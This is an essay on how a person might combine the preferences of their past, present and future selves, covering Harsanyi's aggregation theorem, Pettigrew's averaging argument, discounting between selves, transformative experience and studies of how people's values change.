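The independence axiom requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.

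If the premises hold, there is a positive weight for each member such that, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking,

group utility of an option = Σ over members *i* of (weight of *i*) × (utility of the option for *i*)

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the proof with two people and some fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. On the group's scale, a banana each has utility 1 and a coconut each has utility 0. We want to know the group utility, *x*, of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

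1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Each of them has an even chance of their fruit in both tosses, so both are indifferent. By the Pareto condition, the group is indifferent too.
2. The first toss has a group expected utility of *x*/2. So *x* must equal the group utility of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus that of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob".
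3. Suppose the group gives 0.7 to "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob". As long as Bob gets a coconut anyway, the group must follow Ann, who finds an apple as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana. "Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" therefore scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
4. Suppose the group gives 0.3 to "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob". By the same reasoning, "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob" scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

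So *x* is 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57, a sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The argument depends mostly on the first step, which requires the group not to care whether good luck comes to both members together or to one at the other's expense.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, as Peitler and Schlag point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024). They add that his original proof contained a mistake, which later economists repaired. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a group that violates the Pareto condition only slightly will still have a utility function close to a weighted sum.

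### Applying the theorem to selves

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities, so it doesn't apply to Maura and Noni, who use different ones. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) suggests working out what each member would prefer if they had the beliefs of whoever is combining the preferences. Under the aggregate rule, Aneri already does this by using only her present credences. The Pareto condition then requires her to respect what her selves would all prefer if they shared her present beliefs, even if they actually prefer something else. This version of the condition is easier to defend because it excludes spurious unanimity.

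The theorem also requires each self to have preferences among gambles. Once Aneri has retired, she will know which career she had and will never have to choose between a 60 per cent chance of one past and a 40 per cent chance of another. Peitler and Schlag note that choices reveal only part of a later self's preferences, because nobody can affect their own past. This is a serious problem if utilities summarise choices, but not if they are real strengths of desire, as Pettigrew thinks.

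A harder problem is that the group in the theorem has the same members whatever it chooses. Fernando's selves meet this condition because his values will change in the same way whatever he does, but Aneri's don't, because her choice of job determines which later self she will have.

Aneri could restore a fixed group of selves by counting every self she might become. Suppose she gives equal weights to her present self, the possible police officer and the possible later conservation officer. The police life scores (3 + 10 + 3)/3, or about 5.3, and the conservation life scores (5 + 1 + 5)/3, or about 3.7. She should join the police if the police officer has more than 2/11 of the total weight. Under Pettigrew's rule, the police officer needs more than 2/7, because the rule leaves out the police officer's rating of 1 for a conservation career. Applying the theorem to all of Aneri's possible selves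 therefore gives a different weighted sum from Pettigrew's.

Alternatively, she could treat "my later self" as a single member who rates the police life at 10 and the conservation life at 5. This leads to his formula, but none of her selves has that preference. Each possible later self prefers its own career, and by a different margin. The Pareto condition is attractive because it requires respect for what the members want, and there is little reason to apply it to a member whose preferences nobody has.

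Pettigrew explains that the zero point of each self's scale also matters when the group's membership changes. In a fixed group, subtracting 4 from all of one member's utilities lowers every option's score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But suppose we subtract 4 from the police officer's utilities, so that 10 and 1 become 6 and −3. With equal weights on her present and later selves, Aneri's police life now scores 4.5 instead of 6.5, while the conservation life still scores 5. She should now choose conservation, even though the officer's preferences haven't changed.

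### How satisfaction is spread over a life

A sum with equal weights does not depend on how evenly utility is spread. In *Measure of Morality*, Wei (2026) gives the example of two people with utilities of 5 and 1, who have the same total as two people with 3 each. Similarly, a life that the young self rates at 5 and the old self at 1 scores the same as a life that both rate at 3.

A weighted sum can reflect some concern for evenness, because each self rates the whole life. A young self who dreads a bleak old age can give a lower rating to a life that ends in one. The sum leaves out only the further idea that it is bad for one self to be much less satisfied than another. Given Brink's point about compensation, this idea is weaker within one life than between two people. But good years do little to compensate an old self who thinks they were wasted.

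Anyone who cares how evenly utility is spread across the selves will have trouble accepting the Pareto condition. Suppose a gamble gives the young self 10 and the old self 0 if a coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. The alternative is a certain 4 for each. Both selves prefer the gamble, because it gives each an expected utility of 5. But the person can foresee that one self will end up with nothing, and may choose the certain 4s for that reason. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several philosophers who would accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but reject it for gambles.

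Other critics, including the economist Peter Diamond, reject the independence axiom instead. Suppose a person can afford one long trip and thinks it equally good to take it at thirty or at seventy. The independence axiom implies that tossing a coin between the two is no better than choosing one. Someone who thinks the coin toss is better, because it gives both selves a fair chance, must reject the axiom.

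For selves, the theorem therefore supports the aggregate rule best in cases like Fernando's, and for people who don't care how satisfaction is spread. It supports the rule much less in cases like Aneri's, where the choice decides which selves will exist.

### Staying close to every self

Pettigrew doesn't rely on Harsanyi's theorem. He starts from what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation. A compromise between people who disagree must differ from what at least some of them think, but it shouldn't differ more than necessary. He illustrates this with three friends who are choosing between the cinema and darts:

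| | Omar | Pepijn | Quentin | Compromise 1 | Compromise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Darts | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both compromises give the cinema 6. For darts, compromise 2 is closer than compromise 1 to each friend's utility. Compromise 2 is a weighted average of the friends' utilities, with weights of 1/12 for Omar, 1/8 for Pepijn and 19/24 for Quentin, but no choice of weights produces compromise 1.

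This holds in general if we use Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps on each option. We can plot each friend as a point on a graph, with the utility of the cinema on one axis and the utility of darts on the other. The weighted averages fill the triangle between the three points. If a compromise isn't a weighted average, it lies outside the triangle, and moving it straight to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three friends. If it is a weighted average, any move takes it further from at least one of them.

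Utilities aren't literally points in space, so Pettigrew has to explain why Euclidean distance is the right measure. He uses a theorem by Marcello D'Agostino and Valentino Dardanoni, which derives it from five conditions:

- The distance between two people depends only on the pairs of numbers they assign, not on which options the numbers are for.
- Adding an option on which they agree exactly doesn't change the distance.
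- If there is only one option, the distance grows continuously with the gap between their two utilities.
- If two people are equally far from a third on some options, and one of them is closer on the rest, that person is closer overall.
- Swapping two of someone's utilities, so that they no longer rank those options as the other person does, increases the distance. Two such swaps increase it equally if the gaps between the utilities involved are the same.

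The first four conditions leave open how much a large gap counts compared with several small ones. The condition about swaps requires squaring the gaps. In the next table, adapted from Pettigrew's example, Anya and Ben both prefer archery to badminton and curling to darts. The last two rows show the effect of swapping Anya's utilities for one of these pairs.

| | Archery | Badminton | Curling | Darts | Sum of gaps from Ben | Sum of squared gaps |
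|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | | |
| Anya | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Anya, archery and badminton swapped | 7 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 42 |
| Anya, curling and darts swapped | 10 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 42 |

Within each pair, Anya's utilities are 3 apart and Ben's are 4 apart, so the two swaps must increase the distance equally. They do if we square the gaps, but not if we simply add them.

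This condition is the most open to doubt. Disagreeing about the order of two options plausibly puts people further apart, but it is much less obvious that the two swaps must matter exactly equally. Without that requirement, the argument can fail. Suppose one self rates two options at 0 and 0, and another rates them at 2 and 2. If we measure distance by adding the gaps between ratings, a compromise of 2 and 0 is 2 away from each self. The selves are 4 apart, so no other compromise is closer to both. The principle would therefore allow this compromise, although it isn't a weighted average.

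Pettigrew could reply that this is a terrible compromise, since it favours the first option when both selves are indifferent. That is a good reason to square the gaps. But the reply relies on the premise that a group should be indifferent when all its members are, which is part of what Harsanyi assumed, so the argument would no longer be independent of Harsanyi's.

There is also a gap between this argument and the aggregate rule. The rule allows different weights in different states, and Aneri's two careers involve different selves. If she joins the police, her selves rate that life at 3 and 10. Any score from 3 to 10 is a weighted average of these ratings, including 3, the score she would get by considering only her least satisfied self. Requiring each life's score to be some weighted average therefore rules out very little. To exclude rules based only on the least satisfied self, she needs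 reasons for her choice of weights, such as a reason not to give that self all the weight.

Pettigrew also argues from ordinary expected utility, which is itself a weighted average. For each way the world might be, he imagines a counterpart of the chooser who has the same values but knows the facts. The walker with the umbrella has one counterpart who knows it will rain and another who knows it will stay dry. The average of their utilities for an option, weighted by her credences, is its expected utility. If averaging is the right way to combine the counterparts' utilities, perhaps it is also the right way to combine those of a person's selves. But the counterparts differ only in what they know, whereas Aneri's selves want different things.

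Pettigrew also admits that it isn't enough to show that averaging has an attractive feature that other methods lack, because each rival is likely to have one of its own. A well-known complaint is about averaging credences, which the principle of minimal mutilation would also require a group to do. Suppose Adila and Benicio have equal weights and learn something that she had thought 80 per cent likely and he had thought 20 per cent likely. If they average their credences and then update the average, they will usually get a different answer than if they each update first and then average. The answers will match if the weights change to 0.8 and 0.2 when they average after updating, and Pettigrew thinks that the weights should change in this way.

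### Other ways to combine selves

This table compares the weighted average with some of its rivals in Aneri's case, counting only her present self and the later self she would have in each career.

| Rule | Police life | Conservation life | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| Unanimity | Officer prefers it | Present self prefers it | None |
| Help the worst-off self | 3 | 5 | Conservation |
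| Multiply the utilities | 30 | 25 | Police |

Under the unanimity rule, one life is better than another only if some self prefers it and no self objects. Aneri can apply this rule without measuring how strongly her selves feel, but she can't use it to choose between lives when her selves disagree, which is when she most needs a rule.

Always helping the worst-off self is the clearest way to avoid sacrificing one self to another, but it is too extreme, because it can give up a large gain to one self to prevent a tiny loss to another. If her present self rated the police life at 4.9 and her later self rated it at 100, the rule would still favour conservation, which both would rate at 5. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on automatic systems that serve many people, considers a similar rule for planning over time, which judges a plan by its worst stage. The paper suggests multiplying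 the scores, instead of adding them, when they can't be compared across times.

Multiplication is attractive when every option has the same members, because doubling one member's utilities then doubles every option's product and leaves the ranking unchanged. When the members differ, rescaling can change the ranking. If we halve the police officer's utilities, the police life's score falls from 30 to 3 × 5 = 15 while the conservation life still scores 25, so Aneri should now choose conservation.

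The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, which multiplies together the members' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Without one, Aneri's present self would presumably take the conservation job. The police life is 2 worse for her present self than that, so she would refuse to bargain. Her later self cannot threaten her or offer anything in return, so bargaining tends to favour whoever is choosing. Peitler and Schlag also point out that no preference satisfying the expected utility axioms would produce Nash's solution or its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Someone who bargains between selves must therefore give up one of Harsanyi's premises.

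### Selves with different patience

Selves can also disagree about how much the future matters. Economists often represent this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a utility once for each period of delay. With a daily discount factor of 0.8, a benefit worth 10 today is worth 8 if it comes tomorrow and 6.4 if it comes the day after.

Someone with a constant discount factor never reverses a plan just because time has passed. But the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed that a group of such people does if it chooses by adding their utilities. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) reports their example, in which Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They always receive the same benefits and choose by adding their utilities.

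| Each receives | Value to Constantine | Value to Patience | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 today | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 tomorrow | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 10 tomorrow | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 15 in two days | 3.75 | 9.6 | 13.35 |

Together, Constantine and Patience prefer 10 today to 15 tomorrow, but they prefer 15 in two days to 10 tomorrow. If they plan to wait for the 15, they will abandon the plan tomorrow. Neither will have changed their mind, since Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15. Constantine has little stake in distant events, so Patience's preference prevails, but he regains influence as the events get closer.

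In *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv apply the result to a single person with several "personalities". They later proved in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) that, when people's time preferences differ, every Pareto-efficient, non-dictatorial way of combining their utilities is inconsistent over time. They also tested how people choose for others in *Present bias and collective dynamic choice in the lab*. Three quarters of the subjects acting as "social planners" showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

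Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the inconsistency comes from using the same weights at every date. A group can keep to its plans if, after every period, it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, tomorrow his weight will be 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38, and hers will be about 0.62. An immediate 10 will then score 10, and 15 a day later will score about 10.27, so they will wait as planned. The weights change by the same arithmetic as Adila's and Benicio's, with discount factors in place of the credences they had given to the news.

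Under this scheme, however, Constantine will have less than 1 per cent of the weight after ten days. Millner and Heal defend this with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at sixty. A planner gives them equal shares, and the impatient Ada spends hers much faster. If the planner returned ten years later and gave the sisters equal weights again, Bertha would have to hand over some of her savings. That seems unfair, because Ada has already had her share.

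The story is less convincing for successive selves. Ada at seventy is the same woman who enjoyed the money at sixty, with the same values. But a later self with new values had no share in the original plan and may never have approved of the spending. Millner and Heal concede that using the same weights afresh may describe choices between generations better than choices within one group. Anyone who sees later selves as more like a new generation has a reason to let them set new weights.

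### The Procrastinator's Peril

Pitis reaches a similar result for artificial agents that have several objectives, and illustrates it with a person who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so play matters mostly today. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, so work tomorrow is nearly as good as work today. Adding the two objectives gives these values:

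| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person will face the same four plans with the same values, and will put off work again. By always choosing the best plan, they play forever, which is the worst plan. Pitis calls this the Procrastinator's Peril.

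To escape, the person must play on the first day and work on the second. Because the two days look alike, they can do this only if their choice depends on what they have already done. Most artificial agents trained by trial and error have a *Markovian* reward function, meaning that the score for an action depends only on the action and the current situation, not on what came before. Pitis proves that if objectives can have different discount factors, no Markovian combined objective can satisfy the expected utility axioms, remain consistent over time and be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. The combined objective would need the same discount factor as each of its parts, and it can't have both 0.5 and 0.9.

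The solution is to record the weights and multiply each by its discount factor every day. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Playing once more before starting work now scores 2.68, and starting work at once scores 2.70, so the person works. The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, not its whole history.

This kind of consistency lets the first self decide permanently, much as resolute choice does. Pitis objects that preferences change, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. Each day, the agent mixes the weights it has carried forward with the weights its current self would start with. The carried-forward weights get a share *η*, between 0 and 1. In one example, the person gradually comes to prefer playing about once every ten days to playing constantly.

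| *η* | Best plan | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then once every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play once every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then work for ever | 3.200 |

With *η* at 0.9, the first self still gets 97 per cent of the most it could have had, and later selves get the occasional play they want. Both can be satisfied because the first self cares very little about the distant future. This would be much harder if the first self had strong views about old age, like the young adventurer who hates the thought of growing old quietly.

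Another solution is to average equivalent delays instead of utilities. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, consider a reward that arrives at an uncertain time. Suppose it is equally likely to come immediately or in two days. Constantine finds this as good as waiting exactly 0.68 days, and Patience finds it as good as waiting exactly 0.89 days. If the group averages these delays, it treats the gamble as a delay of about 0.78 days. Mu and colleagues prove that a group that averages this way respects unanimous preferences and never reverses a ranking when both rewards are delayed equally. But its preferences violate the independence axiom, so this isn't the weighted sum of utilities that Harsanyi argued for.

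### A sum for present-biased selves

Constantine and Patience are each consistent over time, but many people aren't. They give extra importance to the present at every moment, so each self wants to save more, starting tomorrow. Economists often write such a self's utility at time *t* as

utility at *t* = *v*(consumption at *t*) + *β* × Σ over later periods of *δ*^(periods from *t*) × *v*(consumption in that period)

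where *v* is the value of consuming a given amount, *δ* is an ordinary discount factor and *β* is a number below 1 that reduces the importance of everything after the present.

Economists usually judge what is best for such a person overall by either unanimity among the selves or "long-run utility", which is the first self's utility with *β* set to 1. Peitler and Schlag object that unanimity often gives no answer and that long-run utility can violate the Pareto condition. Take someone with *β* equal to 1 and *δ* equal to 0.9, whose utility is proportional to consumption. Consuming 10 now and nothing next year has a long-run utility of 10, and so does consuming 1 now and 10 next year. If later selves don't care about the past, next year's self strictly prefers the second plan, while the first self and every self after next year's are indifferent. The Pareto condition therefore requires ranking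 the second plan higher, but long-run utility ranks the two equally.

One proposal is to add up all the selves' utilities, with each scaled by its best and worst outcomes. This rule follows from the expected utility axioms, a strong Pareto condition, equal treatment of all selves and limits on how far irrelevant options can affect the result. Under it, a person should consume more as they get older. For example, with three periods, *β* at 0.7 and *δ* at 0.9, consumption in the first period matters only to the first self and has a total weight of 1 before scaling. The weight rises to 1.63 in the second period, when consumption matters to two selves, and to 2.20 in the third, when it matters to all three.

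Peitler and Schlag acknowledge that this recommendation depends on assuming that later selves are indifferent to the past. That assumption is doubtful, because people look back on their youth with pleasure or regret. If each self cared about past years as much as about equally distant future ones, the three weights would be 2.20, 2.26 and 2.20, and the reason for consuming more with age would almost disappear.

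## Comparing strength of desire between selves

Aneri's average of 6.5 for the police life makes sense only if her present self's 3 and her later self's 10 are on the same scale. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is as warm as a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but averaging the two readings gives 44, which isn't the temperature of either room on either scale. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with first raising this problem for the selves of one person, in 2015. Economists had long argued about the same problem in comparing different people.

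### What gambles measure

The gambles a person takes show how strong one self's desires are relative to each other. In Harsanyi's example, if someone risks his life to escape a government that has barred him from university, we can be fairly sure that he cares a great deal about education. But the risk shows only how much he wants an education compared with other things he wants, such as staying alive. A person whose desires were all half as strong would take the same risk.

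In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) argues that gambles can mismeasure even a single self's desires. Measuring desires with gambles assumes that a risk matters only because of its possible outcomes. But mountaineers value a climb partly for its dangers, and a perfectly safe climb would be a different experience. Similarly, a new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some colleagues, and may later be proud of having helped students without becoming jaded. One could try to include the risk in the outcome, as in "staying committed when I might have become jaded". But to measure the desire for that outcome, the teacher would have to imagine it as a prize in a gamble, which adds a new risk.

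Even if gambles measure each self's utilities well, they leave the zero and the unit of each scale arbitrary, and both can change which career Aneri should choose. If we halve every number on the police officer's scale, her 10 becomes 5, the police life averages 4, and Aneri should choose conservation. Moving the officer's zero can also reverse the choice, as it did when we subtracted 4 from all her utilities.

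Aneri's selves need a common zero as well as a common unit because her choice decides which later self will exist. She would have a police officer's scale in one life and a conservation officer's in the other. Fernando's selves need only a common unit because he will have the same later self whether or not he signs his pension agreement.

### Attempts to match two scales

Two reliable comparisons are enough to match two scales, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix how Celsius relates to Fahrenheit.

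Harsanyi thought that people could compare the strength of different people's desires by imagining being someone else. Aneri can prefer being her friend Ben with one outcome to being her friend Camille with another, and she can consider gambles over these combinations. Harsanyi called preferences of this kind empathetic preferences. Aneri can apply the same idea to her own selves. Suppose she thinks it would be best to have an officer's values and work for the police, and worst to have an officer's values and work in conservation, and she gives these combinations 10 and 1. If having her present values and working in conservation seems as good as a 4/9 chance of the best combination and a 5/9 chance of the worst, it gets 1 + 4/9 × 9 = 5. If having her present values and working for the police seems as good as a 2/9 chance of the best and a 7/9 chance of the worst, it gets 3.

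This works only if she can imagine the officer's point of view accurately. Pettigrew points out that the most troubling choices are often those in which the later self is hardest to imagine. A childless person may have no idea whether losing their job now would be worse than seeing their child lose one in thirty years. Aneri's present values may also distort the comparison. If she finds conformity faintly contemptible, she may dislike the thought of being the officer no matter how satisfied the officer would be. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, find that such preferences make more sense than critics had supposed, but don't think they offer a promising way to compare people's well-being if well-being consists in getting what one wants.

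Another proposal assigns a utility of 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. This requires no empathy, but it lets irrelevant possibilities affect the utilities. Pettigrew imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of more horrifying things that could happen to the people he loves. Suppose lemon ice cream has a utility of 0.6 for him, and he then thinks of a horror so bad that his old worst outcome is halfway between it and his best. The horror gets 0 and the ice cream rises to 0.8, although he doesn't want it any more than before.

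The rule also gives a strange result if Aneri considers only her two careers. Her present self would give 0 to the police and 1 to conservation, and the officer would do the reverse. The conservation life would therefore score 1, and the police life would score less than 1 as long as her present self had any weight. Under the rule, she should choose conservation however much the officer would love police work.

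One could instead look for outcomes that both selves value equally. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested this for comparing moral theories. Rival theories of rights may rank torture and killing differently, but they should agree about outcomes in which nobody violates anyone's rights. Aneri might say that joining the police wouldn't change how much she values chocolate or vanilla ice cream. But she assigns utilities to whole outcomes, which include her career. Suppose chocolate ice cream adds 1 to the utility of any life. If Aneri now thinks the two careers equally likely, the prospect of eating chocolate ice cream has a utility of 5 for her, the average of 3 + 1 and 5 + 1. Once she is a police officer, she knows which career she has, so the same prospect has a utility of 10 + 1 = 11 for her.

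The difference between the flavours might stay the same. If swapping vanilla for chocolate improves any life by the same amount before and after the change, the two selves have a common unit. A common unit would be enough for Fernando, but it doesn't give Aneri a common zero.

### Matching intervals

Pettigrew proposes that a person consider how much their utility for an outcome has changed, then find two outcomes whose utilities used to differ by exactly that amount. Two such comparisons fix the zero and the unit of the present self's utility scale relative to the past self's.

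Suppose Aneri now rates unemployment at 1, police work at 3, conservation at 5 and running a nature reserve at 8. She joins the police, and some years later she judges that her rating of police work has risen by the gap she used to see between unemployment and running a reserve. That gap was 7, so she now rates police work at 3 + 7 = 10. She also judges that her rating of conservation has fallen by the gap she used to see between unemployment and conservation, which was 4, so she now rates conservation at 5 − 4 = 1. We can then use gambles to fill in the rest of her new scale. If running a reserve now seems to her as good as a one-third chance of police work and a two-thirds chance of conservation, its new rating is 1 + 1/3 × 9 = 4.

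Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask this of people, because they need to compare only differences and don't have to sense how strong a desire is in absolute terms. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because if Aneri knows that her desire for police work has risen by 7 from 3, she also knows that she now wants it as much as her earlier self would have wanted something rated at 10. She has therefore compared the strength of two selves' desires directly, and the method can't help someone who can't make that comparison.

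People seem able to make rough comparisons of this kind. A parent might say that work used to matter more than anything and now matters about as much as the garden once did. But the parent is remembering old desires from the point of view of someone who now has different ones. Aneri hasn't had the career yet, so she has to predict what the officer would say, or ask serving officers how their own values have changed.

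A rough answer may be enough. With equal weights, she should join if the officer would rate police work above 7, because (3 + 7)/2 = 5. So she only needs to know whether her utility for police work would rise by more than twice the gap she now sees between the two jobs. If her best guess is three and a half times that gap, the guess can be quite inaccurate and she can still choose correctly.

### Knowing what a later self would want

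A shared scale doesn't help Aneri if she can't know what numbers to put on it, and L. A. Paul objects that people can't know this for some unfamiliar experiences. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. She can't know what it is like to see red until she leaves. Paul thinks becoming a parent is like this for many people. A life's value depends partly on what it is like to live it, and Paul argues that a person can judge this only by imagining it, which requires some similar experience. Paul (2019) makes the same point with an offer to become a vampire, since nobody can know what that is like without becoming one.

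The objection applies to people who want to decide by calculating expected utility. If a choice is rational whenever it has the highest expected utility, a person can choose rationally without knowing the expected utilities. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would. The choice may be the best available, but the reasoning is poor.

Paul's solution is to ask whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, however good or bad it turns out to be. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else that matters about the life, including its moral value and how well it serves the person's long-term goals. Villiger (2024) notes in *Transformative Experience* that Paul's solution also doesn't help someone who must choose between two unfamiliar experiences.

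Pettigrew and several other philosophers think that a person can treat uncertainty about their own utilities like uncertainty about the weather. Suppose 30 per cent of parents rate parenthood at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10. If someone uses these figures as credences about their own utility, and is sure that an application to adopt would succeed, the expected utility of applying is 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. They should apply only if they rate remaining child-free below −0.8. The aggregate rule already does this, because its states include what the person values.

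Paul replies that such a choice would not be authentic. A person choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream imagines eating each, and so chooses from their own point of view. Someone who relies on statistics about other parents would be "alienated" from the decision, much like someone who follows society's moral rules instead of their own conscience. Pettigrew answers that the prospective parent uses the statistics to find out what they themselves value, which a person who defers to society's rules isn't trying to do.

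This answer is convincing when the person's values will stay the same. It is less complete for Aneri, because statistics about police officers would show her what the officer would want, which isn't what she wants now. But, as with Railton's point about alienation, that is a reason to give the officer's desires less weight, not to think they are unknowable.

Imagination may also be less limited than Paul supposes. Villiger reports a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This doesn't mean they predict either well. Harman (2015), in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony*, defends relying on what parents say about the value of their lives. She considers the objection that parents may mistake gladness that their children exist for a sign that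 their own lives are better, but thinks their testimony is still generally good enough to rely on.

### Moss's argument about knowledge

Sarah Moss defends Paul's conclusion differently. She holds that credences, like ordinary beliefs, can count as knowledge, and that only credences that do give a person a reason to act. Suppose you meet a man you know is 35, and become 0.7 per cent confident that he will die within a year because that is the rate for all living people. You can't rule out that the rate for 35-year-olds is quite different, so your credence isn't knowledge. Someone who relies on figures for all parents has the same problem, because adoptive parents, or parents with a lot of family support, may rate parenthood differently.

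Pettigrew agrees that simply copying one statistic is a mistake, but he thinks this is because the resulting credences are unjustified. A person can correct this without reaching knowledge. For example, someone more anxious than most people can estimate how anxious parents differ from other parents and allow for their uncertainty about the estimate. Suppose this raises their credence in −12 to 0.4 and lowers their credence in 3 to 0.5. The score for applying to adopt then falls from −0.8 to −2.3.

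Moss's standard also seems too strict for ordinary decisions. A doctor may know that a treatment cured 98 per cent of patients in a trial, but can't rule out that this patient belongs to a group with a different rate. And Pettigrew argues that someone deciding whether to take an umbrella may do at least as well with a justified belief that rain is at least 90 per cent likely as with knowledge that it is at least 50 per cent likely. He is right that people can reasonably act on careful estimates, but they still need evidence about how people like them change.

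### How much values change

Psychologists often measure values by asking people to rate the importance of ten broad aims, including security, conformity, self-direction and power. Few studies have followed the same adults for long. *Are values stable throughout adulthood* describes a study by Anat Bardi and colleagues, who questioned Australian adults twice, two years apart. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of ratings would mean that people kept the same positions relative to one another, and a correlation of 0 would mean that earlier ratings didn't help predict later ones. The correlation was 0.58 for self-direction, the most stable value, and 0.26 for power, the least stable. Part of the apparent change is probably noise, because people don't answer a questionnaire the same way twice.

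Bardi and colleagues also questioned police trainees in England before their training and nine months after it. The results suggest that people are more likely to strengthen a value they already hold than one that opposes their values. Aneri values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so police work may change her less than it would change a more conformist recruit. But nine months may be too short to show how a career would change her.

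Researchers have also found changes in values after major events. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* lists studies of such changes after serious illness, migration, war and military service in Afghanistan. Some of these changes fade. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes a study of young Israelis, who gave more importance to security, tradition and power during the 2006 war with Lebanon, and less to self-direction, pleasure and benevolence. Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but soon returned to their earlier level. Someone planning for the next thirty years should therefore be careful about assuming that the values they have during a crisis will last.

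Slow changes with age are also hard to forecast because, as *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* explains, comparing old and young people at one time can't separate the effects of ageing from those of belonging to a different generation. In German survey answers from the early 1990s, family mattered most to people at around 30 and became less important by around 60. In answers from 2004 and 2008, its importance also peaked at around 30 but then stayed fairly steady.

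### How well people predict the change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. In one study, they asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68, recruited through a television show's website, how important ten values were to them now. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. They compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life, such as the change that 30-year-olds expected by 40 and the change that 40-year-olds remembered since 30. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller at older ages but remained among people over 50.

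People might exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality, using data from 7,519 people in a separate survey and 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, roughly a decade apart. In the table, higher numbers mean less change.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Actual scores, about ten years apart | 0.52 |
| Present and remembered personality | 0.51 |
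| Present and predicted personality | 0.65 |

People remembered about as much change as the repeated tests measured, but predicted less. The researchers found a similar gap when they asked 7,130 people about things easier to remember, such as the name of their best friend ten years earlier. In a further study of 170 people, participants would overpay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time.

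Jarrett (2013) objected that the researchers never followed up with people to see whether their predictions came true. The check against repeated tests partly answers this objection for personality, although it used different people and a different test. There was no such check for values, so faulty memory may explain some of the gap there.

*Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* suggests that people may judge how much they change by what they believe about normal development. In one of its studies, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further change, which roughly matches how these traits usually develop. This could explain why someone expects to change less in the future than they think they did in the past. It doesn't by itself explain why 30-year-olds expect to change less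 by 40 than 40-year-olds remember changing since 30.

Studies that tracked people's life satisfaction over time have had different results. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Harris and Busseri (2020) defend their study of 2,390 American adults who had answered a long-running survey three times, about nine years apart. The second time, participants also rated how satisfied they had been ten years earlier and how satisfied they expected to be ten years later. Harris and Busseri compared these answers with the participants' actual ratings from nine years before and after. Most people were accurate about the future or expected too much change. Quoidbach and colleagues replied that the study had focused on average trends instead of differences between individuals, but Harris and Busseri disputed this.

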